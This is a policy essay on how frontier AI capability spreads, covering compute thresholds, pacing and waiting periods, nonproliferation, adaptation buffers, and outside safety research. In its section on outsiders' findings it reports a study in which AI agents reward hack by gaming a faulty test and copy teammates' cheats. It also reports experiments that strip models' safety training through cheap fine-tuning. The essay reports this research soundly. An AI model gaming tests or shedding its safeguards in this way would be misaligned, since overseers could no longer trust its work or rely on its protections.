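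They also disagree about whether defenders gain from the spread of AI. In cybersecurity, defenders can find and fix flaws with the same models attackers use. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave some defenders a head start, but small companies, the kind attackers could target with Kimi K3, mostly had to wait for public models. Open-weight models would give these companies cheaper tools, if they had the staff to use them. Defending against a new pathogen is harder, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

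In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) say the spread of AI could strengthen defences, share its benefits and reduce concentrated power, but could also make it harder for developers to agree on safety practices. The group, which includes researchers from China, North America and Europe, is uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. But if an AI could quickly improve itself, with little computing power or human help, to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people, the group wants developers to prevent it from spreading until society has shown that it can withstand such attacks.

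## What rules can achieve when capability spreads

Governments can respond to the spread of powerful AI by overseeing the companies that first develop new capabilities, trying to keep those capabilities from everyone else, or preparing society before the capabilities become widely available. Current AI safety laws mostly apply to the leading companies, an approach that works less well as more developers catch up.

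What a rule can achieve depends on its target. In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguished frontier targets from fixed-capability targets in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most capable at the time, which few developers can afford to build. A fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. That ability gets harder to control every year because it keeps getting cheaper to obtain.

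### Overseeing the leaders

If dangerous capabilities appear first at the companies that spend the most on compute, a government can find the worst risks early by watching only those companies and requiring them to test their models. Cloud providers can check who their biggest customers are and shut down a model that is causing harm. Pilz and colleagues think such oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

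In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes making much of this compulsory (Amodei, 2026). Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use a new one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training or release. Amodei also wants to limit how fast companies advance.

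Amodei also hopes that good practice will spread without laws. When a company publishes a safety method, competitors can adopt it more easily, and they have a reason to do so if job candidates and customers prefer careful companies. This can work between companies that compete for the same people and customers, but it gives Amodei's company less influence over a Chinese developer that recruits elsewhere and releases its models for free.

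The rules in force are milder than his plan. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who report dangers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require companies above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

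The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

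At the federal level, the United States relies on promises from companies. The main set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems they shouldn't. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the board. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. The White House later gave the companies until 31 December to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors.

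These rules fit a world in which a few rich American companies are far ahead. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed the accord. The revenue tests in California and New York leave out some of the followers, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, whose revenues were far below $500 million a year in 2025. The European law applies to anyone, however small, who offers a model in Europe, but fining a developer can't recall weights it has already published.

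### How compute thresholds wear out

A major advantage of a compute threshold, Kembery points out, is that a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how much compute it will take. Regulators can therefore ask for extra testing before anyone knows what the model can do. The disadvantage is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

If training becomes g times as efficient each year, the time until a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes only 10²⁵ is:

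years = ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

If efficiency triples every year, this comes to 2.1 years. The table gives the results for that rate and other estimates of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|
| 2.5× (Tadepalli) | 30 months |
| 2.7× (the estimate Kembery cites, a doubling every 8.4 months) | 28 months |
| 3× | 25 months |
| 10× (Anson Ho's guess) | 12 months |

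Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation but not the number of operations, so they don't appear in the formula. A threshold in FLOP therefore becomes outdated more slowly than one in dollars would.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already misses some strong models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, yet both score higher on Epoch's capability index than GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are above the threshold. Kimi K2.5 would reach the threshold only if it took over 70% more compute than Epoch estimates. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a borderline case. The standard rule for estimating training compute gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pretraining alone, but the Act also counts later training and the compute used to generate synthetic data, so V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold.

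The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. This makes the threshold less of a loophole, but someone has to notice and test the model first, so regulators lose the advance warning that made a compute threshold attractive.

California's limit is ten times higher, and even some leading models may fall below it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but calls the figure speculative.

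Lawmakers could move the thresholds, but they would have to decide what the thresholds are for. To keep covering models with the same capability as efficiency triples each year, the European Act's limit would have had to fall to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP since the Act became law in August 2024. It would then apply to Upstage's Solar Open, a model well behind the frontier that took roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. To keep covering only the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year, the limit would have had to rise to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two limits are already more than 500-fold apart, so one number can't serve both purposes for long.

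AI could make the problem worse. Kembery describes a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models help researchers find more efficient methods and so reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. Some specialised models already need little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ FLOP according to Pilz and colleagues, or 100,000 times less than the European threshold. They expect similar tools to matter for biological weapons.

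### Slowing down with followers close behind

Rules for the leading companies could also control how fast they improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he proposed requiring a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

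The wait before a company can use a new model is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The company could continue its research with its previous model, but the delays would add up because each new generation has to wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months.

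Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gets a similar result for a wait of 60 to 90 days. That wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain. They are based on the assumption that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027.

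Whether the leaders can do this without losing their lead depends on how close the followers are. Published estimates of the lag include about three months (for Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December), four months (Epoch AI's average for open-weight models in early 2026) and eight months (CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro). The table shows how much of each lead the leaders would use up if followers didn't wait and lost nothing when the leaders slowed down.

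| Followers' lag | One 60-day wait | One 90-day wait | Total delay of 126 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 66% | 99% | 138% |
| 4 months | 49% | 74% | 103% |
| 8 months | 25% | 37% | 52% |

Above 100%, the followers would get there first. But the last column concerns a time when AI does most AI research, and the leaders may be further ahead by then because they have more chips to run AI researchers on.

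The eight-month row is probably the most realistic for a single wait. The wait would start when a company finished training a model, so the relevant lead includes the time before release, when only the company's staff can use the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 253 days after Anthropic's employees first had a model of about that level. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have used up 24% to 36% of that lead.

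The cost is lower if followers depend on the leaders. Suppose that a delay D to the leaders also delays the followers by a share s of D, because they have fewer new ideas to copy and weaker models to learn from. The lead then shrinks by:

lead lost = (1 − s) × D

If s is one half, a total delay of 126 days shortens the leaders' lead by 63 days. That is 69% of a three-month lead, 52% of a four-month lead or 26% of an eight-month lead. If followers did no independent research, s would be 1 and slowing down would not shorten the leaders' lead. Chinese developers clearly do a good deal of their own research, so s is less than 1, but nobody has measured it.

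The details of the rule could also change how much followers benefit. Amodei's waiting period applies to using a model for AI research, not to selling it to the public. If a company released a new model during the wait, a foreign competitor could use it for research before the company could. Delaying the release too would prevent this, but would cost the company income.

American competitors would have to wait too, so none would gain on another. As in Gan's racing model, a common rule would let each company be more careful than it could risk being alone. Only foreign developers would catch up.

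Amodei wrote in September that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two". A year is longer than any of the three lags, so American companies could slow down that much and stay ahead only if China slowed down too, or if followers depended heavily on the leaders. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. But he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

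Lifland thinks the danger will be very small only after many years of slower progress. The American lead is far too short to allow that, so he thinks it would take an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. But Pilz and colleagues point out that as training gets cheaper, more and more developers have to take part in any long pause.

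For now, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, or 15% of an eight-month lead. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that another six generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

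### Restricting the spread

The most ambitious way to limit the spread of dangerous AI is to treat it like nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to track advanced chips and developers to guard the weights of dangerous models. They also want models to have safeguards against helping with attacks. The aim is to keep terrorists and other malicious people from getting AI that could help them cause a catastrophe.

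Toner agrees that this danger is real but thinks the plan would fail because it targets a fixed level of capability. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, which would make uranium more like AI. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

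Export controls have less of this problem if their purpose is to limit who can compete at the frontier. They can't stop someone from putting eight graphics chips in a basement, as Toner notes, but clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips are much easier to control. Chinese developers have so far followed the American leaders within months without overtaking them, which is consistent with this. The controls may help the United States keep its lead without keeping any particular capability out of China for long.

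Limits on open-weight models would have to be international to work. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an American ban on publishing weights wouldn't affect them.

The House committee chairs' report of November 2026 focuses on American customers instead. The chairs warn that replacing Chinese models after companies have built products on them would take years. They recommend banning those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models as an alternative. These measures could protect agencies and utilities from hidden flaws or dependence on a foreign supplier, but wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the same Chinese models. More American open models would also make AI more widely available, which is contrary to the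 aim of nonproliferation.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assume that many developers could eventually build dangerous AI. In November 2025, they proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips.

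These limits are strict enough for today's methods. A secret cluster of sixteen chips, running at the speed DeepSeek got from similar ones, would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if Steven Byrnes is right that a new algorithm could reach human-level AI with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the same cluster could get to human-level AI in six weeks. The MIRI researchers therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They acknowledge that better methods could still undermine the agreement, and that governments aren't yet willing to sign it.

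A ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large data centres, since a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers. It would also restrict many researchers who have no dangerous aim. If Byrnes is wrong about the algorithm, monitoring large data centres might be enough, and the inspections required by the agreement would be far less intrusive.

### Preparing society

Toner would rather use the time before a capability spreads than try to stop the spread for good. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when a leading company's model shows what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when a model with the same capability is widely available.

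On cybersecurity, governments could use the buffer to train the operators of power grids and water systems, have defensive tools built with the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological threats, they could watch for unusual outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment, invest in drugs that work against many viruses, and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers these only as examples.

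A government can also lengthen the buffer by persuading developers to wait before publishing the weights of a model with a new dangerous ability, or by preparing earlier if researchers can forecast which abilities are coming. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, so Toner considered the buffer for that ability to have already begun. Open-weight models have since passed OpenAI's early-2025 models in general capability, so that buffer may now be over.

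Preparation depends on early warning from the leading developers. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require the biggest developers to test for dangerous abilities and to share the results, publicly or with selected agencies. The American state laws do only part of this. The authorities learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong, but a model can become very good at hacking without causing any incident. Developers may also miss an ability that users discover after the release, which leaves society little or no time to prepare.

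Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on stopping the spread or on making each model behave well. They also think organisations change more slowly than AI improves, which supports their case for starting now but also suggests that a buffer of a few months may be too short.

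Software patching shows the difficulty. Suppose a leader's new model can find flaws in widely used programs. Before attackers get a similar model, defenders have to find the flaws with the leader's model, the software makers have to write fixes, and everyone who uses the programs has to install them. If half of the machines that still lack the fix install it every h days, the share still exposed at the end of the buffer is:

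exposed share = 2^(−(B − P)/h)

Here B is the length of the buffer in days and P is the number of days until the fix is ready.

In October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber ability, which makes B about 200 days. But GLM-5.3, whose abilities Anthropic compared to those of Claude Mythos Preview, came out only 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The other numbers are assumptions. Finding the flaws takes 60 days, and writing the fix takes another 90, the deadline that security researchers often give software makers. If AI helped the makers write the fix in 30 days, P would fall from 150 to 90. h is 30 days for quick users, such as people whose phones update automatically, and 180 for slow ones, such as hospitals with old equipment.

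| Buffer | Fix ready after | Quick users still exposed | Slow users still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 150 days | 31% | 82% |
| 200 days | 90 days | 8% | 65% |
| 129 days | 150 days | 100% | 100% |
| 129 days | 90 days | 41% | 86% |

Writing fixes faster helps users who install them quickly a lot, but it leaves most slow users exposed, even with the longer buffer. To protect hospitals, somebody has to pay for new equipment and for staff who can install updates without interrupting care. Kapoor and colleagues expect this kind of organisational change to be slow, but most of it can begin before anyone knows which flaws a new model will find.

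The calculation may even be optimistic, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. With AI's help, they could work out how to exploit it before slow users install the update, and well before the buffer ends. On the other hand, defenders can disconnect a vulnerable machine from the internet or watch it more closely instead of fixing it.

### When attackers have the advantage

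Even a long buffer may not help if attacking is much easier than defending, as it may be in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not be enough to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

When models are near a performance ceiling, defenders may not have a stronger model than attackers. Defenders can still use more computing power, but that doesn't help much if the slow part is making and distributing a vaccine.

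Some protections work without a better model or advance knowledge of the pathogen. Good masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases, and a company that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one no matter which model the customer used. Screening is also a form of nonproliferation, but it restricts a physical product from a limited number of suppliers. It works only if nearly all of them take part, and it becomes less effective as laboratories buy machines to make their own DNA.

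If these protections aren't enough, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the dangerous capability itself, for example with a moratorium on one area of research. They recommend creating the legal powers to do this before anyone needs them. Such a moratorium would still target a fixed level of capability and would get harder to enforce every year, but even a delay could give people time to build stockpiles and vaccine factories.

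Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will always work, and is especially doubtful if several new threats arrive within a few years. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with no buffer of time to adapt. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people, and has much less confidence that adaptation would work against a loss of control. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of living with machines more capable than humans.

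## The case for safety research outside the leading companies

If society can't adapt to losing control of an AI, developers need ways to prevent it, which researchers are still working out. The leading companies have the strongest models and far more computing power than anyone else who studies AI safety, but most full-time technical safety researchers seem to work elsewhere.

### Who does safety research now

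The newest detailed headcount dates from September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations that do technical safety research, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. The table groups these staff by employer.

| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
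| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, smaller companies and independent researchers | 332 | 55% |

The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. Some readers thought the company figures were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40 people instead of 30. Another noticed that the author kept revising the figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher.

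The number of company researchers depends heavily on who counts as one. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published in March, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their staff, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 worked at OpenAI, where the September headcount included only 15. Replacing the 90 in the table with 373 would raise the companies' share to 42%. But that mixes two definitions, and a looser definition would probably add people outside the companies too.

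Far more people publish on AI safety than work on it full time. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found 20,690 authors of papers on AI safety or ethics. Safety papers have become more common at the main machine learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of all accepted papers. Another count, which used a language model to classify papers from three large conferences by title and abstract, found that the share reached 8.3% in 2026.

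In the second count, Google DeepMind staff helped write 107 of about 2,300 safety papers since 2019, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51, so the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the papers. The count doesn't separate universities from nonprofits. It also covers only conference papers, although a lot of safety research appears in reports and blog posts. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* point out that Anthropic publishes many of its posts on a separate site, which such counts can miss.

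The companies play a bigger part in the best-known work. *What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship across 200 influential safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most of these papers, but universities were better connected to the rest of the field. Fewer than 10% of authors had worked at more than one kind of institution or changed employers between papers, yet they made up over 60% of the best-connected quarter of authors. The researchers chose the papers by hand, and commenters thought 200 was too few.

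### Why the companies' own research may not be enough

If many developers can build powerful AI, all of them need safety methods. Amodei writes that in such a world, how developers build AI matters enormously, including how carefully they train a model and how well they can look inside it. A method that one company keeps to itself can't help the others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that companies increasingly keep their research findings internal.

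This argument supports publishing safety research, which companies can do too. But outside researchers often work on open-weight models, so their methods are more likely to suit developers who release such models. A free method saves these developers the work of inventing it, but they still have to implement it, and a developer that has never published a safety framework may not bother.

Outside research is also needed because companies benefit from favourable findings about their own models. A company that discovers a serious fault may have to delay a release. Even if its researchers are honest, it can choose easier tests, stop looking sooner or publish less. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, came much closer to the frontier in the company's own tests than in CAISI's. Those tests measured capability, but a company has at least as much reason to make its model look safe.

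Evidence of such bias in safety research is weaker. In the journal version of the same governance study, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) compared 1,178 papers on AI risk and reliability from five companies and six American universities, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. In the earlier version, they argue that this neglects problems that appear once people use the products. A commercial motive could explain the pattern, but many safety researchers would also ask a company to work on alignment and testing. Outside researchers have interests too, since alarming results attract attention and grants.

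Outsiders may also notice faults that insiders miss. Konwinski thinks that having less money can itself push researchers towards alignment methods and tests that the big companies overlook. The formula for the unilateralist's curse is useful here, because one success is enough. If each of n teams has an independent 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is:

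1 − 0.8ⁿ

If each team has an independent 20% chance of finding each flaw that its methods can reveal, and every team's methods can reveal all the flaws, five teams would find 67% of them on average and ten would find 89%. But if the companies' methods can reveal only half of the flaws and outsiders' methods only the other half, ten company teams would find 45% on average, while five company teams and five outside teams would find 67%. The benefit comes from the different methods, so even ten outside teams that copied the companies' approach would add much less.

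Outside researchers don't automatically take up the topics that companies neglect. According to one review of the companies' safety papers, the companies probably have little incentive to work on three topics: the behaviour of many AIs together, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Yet the count of about 2,300 conference papers included only five on model organisms and 45 on groups of AIs, compared with 657 on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings.

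Governments need experts who don't work for the companies they regulate. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Officials can't judge such standards if everyone who understands them works for the companies. AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 showed that public institutes can do demanding technical work themselves. Meeting this need would take only a few hundred independent specialists, not a large research field, though universities would have to train many of them.

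### What outsiders have found

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School used commercial models to study how cheating spreads between AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, and Vaid changed this record between conditions.

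| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Catching a cheat isn't enough if other agents can read it. A warning from an honest teammate worked better, cutting the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84 in one experiment. It helped much less once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

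Some agents cheated without an example. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A company that tested its model alone, with different instructions, could easily miss the problem.

Vaid could also compare models from competing companies. Every OpenAI model tested showed the effect, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold in other settings, because another team found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid tested only one kind of task and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in real use.

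Researchers who pay only for a model's answers can't see what happens inside it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's parameters. For this part of the work, Vaid used Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B and trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity. The probe learned to recognise when someone had told the model it was allowed to cheat.

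On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. A teammate's cheat seems to have served partly as permission. The label may have strengthened this effect, but the margins of error overlap.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also change the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments that did this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 in computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with about a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that further training could weaken a model's safeguards even when the data was harmless.

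### Whether findings on open-weight models apply to the strongest ones

Outsiders can look inside only the models they can download, which are months behind the best. A stronger model might have faults that a weaker one doesn't, and a method that controls the weaker model might fail on the stronger one. If so, much outside research would be about the wrong systems.

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring leading companies to release small versions of their models for research. It discusses steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that make a behaviour more or less likely. Researchers found steering vectors in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for much larger ones. Across seven behaviours, including refusing requests and flattering users, the translated vectors typically came within 5% to 10%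 of vectors made for the larger model.

This may work because models represent words in similar ways. In a related study, the relationships between words were nearly the same in models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, with a correlation above 0.9. A simple formula fitted to 100,000 random tokens could translate one model's representations into another's.

Both results support starting with small models, but a 70-billion-parameter model is one-fortieth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Translating a vector also requires access to the larger model's internals, so outsiders couldn't check that it worked on a closed model. The company would have to run the check itself or give them access.

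Findings from fine-tuning open-weight models have only sometimes held for closed models. After others had used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards of open-weight models, Zhan and colleagues did the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that ordinary training data made open models less safe, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became slightly safer. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had built protections into its service, but they couldn't see what it had done. The underlying model may have had the same weakness as the open ones, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it did.

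Direct comparisons also show that closed models refuse more. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that helps patients. The median violation rate was 24% for closed models and 73% for open-weight ones. Age explains some of the variation, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model, did as badly as the worst open-weight models.

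*SciHazard* (2026), a test of 31 models on dangerous scientific requests, found a smaller difference. Closed models refused 58% of the time and open ones 44%. When they answered, the average harm was nearly the same (2.49 for closed and 2.63 for open). Refusal rates in open-weight models are therefore a poor guide to those in closed models, but the two groups' answers may be more alike.

Vaid found the same contagion in OpenAI's closed models and two open ones, but not in Claude Opus 5.5. Whether a model has a fault may therefore depend more on who developed it than on whether its weights are public. It makes sense to look for a fault in open-weight models first, where researchers can study the cause, and then check for it in each leading company's model.

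*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) goes further and argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies how they work, because their developers disclose too little. It adds that a better reported score doesn't justify choosing a closed model. This is persuasive for questions about how language models work in general, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the strongest model can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can do yet.

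Open-weight models are also worth studying because people use them. A study of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be useful even if its results didn't apply to Claude.

### What more outside research could cost

Safety research can make AI more capable, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. In the main version of the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The company also loses little by committing a fixed share to safety research before it knows how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capability.

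It is hard to tell which research advances capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI by limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research, with a separate supplement to define such research. Safety research can advance capability whether it is done inside or outside the companies, so this is mainly a reason to choose projects carefully. A test for dangerous abilities probably improves a model less than a new training method does. But when outsiders publish a method that improves models, both the leading companies and their followers can use it.

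Publication can also help people who want to do harm. Anyone who reads that $200 is enough to remove a model's safeguards learns that the attempt is worth making. With a closed model, researchers can tell the company first and publish after it has fixed the problem. *MAIAM* proposes giving people different levels of access according to the risk, which would let trusted researchers study dangerous abilities without making them available to everyone. Neither solution works for weights that people have already downloaded, but publishing the weakness at least warns governments and businesses not to rely on the safeguards, and researchers can leave out details that would make an attack easier.

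A more practical objection is that the best researchers may get more done inside a company. Anthropic estimated that it used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The same share of its 2025 spending on research and training compute would be about $250 million.

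How much this matters depends on how many developers there are. Suppose N developers are equally risky, and a researcher's work inside one of them helps only that company. Published outside work helps the share a of developers that adopt it. The researcher then does more good inside if:

k > aN

Here k is the researcher's productivity inside a company divided by their productivity outside. With three developers that all adopt published methods, the researcher would have to be more than three times as productive inside. With ten developers, the figure is ten, or five if only half of them adopt the methods. The comparison somewhat understates the value of working inside a company, because companies publish part of their safety research. Companies also differ in risk, so a job at the most dangerous one may be worth more than the formula suggests.

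A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, an essay about outsiders' access to the best models, adds that someone who joins a company hoping to be at the leading one when safety work matters most will probably pick the wrong one. Three companies are close together now, but only one may be ahead by then. Even that company might let only a small group of employees use its best model. The commenter therefore expects most good safety researchers to be outside the leading company then, including many who work for its competitors.

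The quality of outside research is also uneven. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, more than three times the number of full-time researchers in the September 2025 headcount. Most are beginners, and organisations struggle to find experienced people to supervise them. If the companies hire more of the experienced researchers, the shortage of supervisors will get worse.

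The best reply is that other people can check published work. Anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat an experiment, although repeating the training would also take the data and code. Vaid's registered plans make it harder to pass off a lucky result as a prediction. Outsiders can't check an unpublished company study. Still, checking takes time, and many weak papers can make the good ones hard to find.

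### If only a few companies can build frontier AI

The argument that all developers need public safety methods depends most on whether the ability to build frontier AI spreads. If only three companies could ever build frontier models, they could share methods directly, and free methods from outsiders would matter much less. The argument holds even if other developers stay a few months behind the leaders, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when a follower builds it later.

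The worry about favourable findings is more serious when there are fewer companies. Competitors have a reason to expose each other's faults, but that reason may be weaker for three companies that plan to write their standards together. Governments would also need independent experts at least as much as they would with more companies, since a mistake by one company would affect more people.

If there were few developers and no strong open-weight models, outsiders' different methods would still help, but only if the companies let them study their models. As AI spreads, outside research becomes more necessary but also easier, because outsiders have more models they can study without permission.

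A small group that built frontier AI with a different method would create a different problem. Steven Byrnes expects a new algorithm based on how the brain learns, and research on the inner workings of language models might not apply to it. The leading companies have little commercial reason to study the safety of a system that nobody has built. The September 2025 headcount lists one full-time researcher, Byrnes, in its category for the safety of brain-like AI.

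## What access and resources outside researchers have

Outside researchers can study an open-weight model freely, but with a closed model they can do only what the developer allows. That is usually much less than the developer's own staff can do, a difference called the model access gap.

### What each kind of access can answer

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) uses a review of published research and interviews with AI researchers to identify what access researchers need. It sorts that access into five categories: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning the model, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and knowing how its developer made it.

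The simplest kind of sampling is to send a model prompts and collect its answers automatically. Without it, outsiders can't check how often a model helps with dangerous requests and have to rely on what the company reports.

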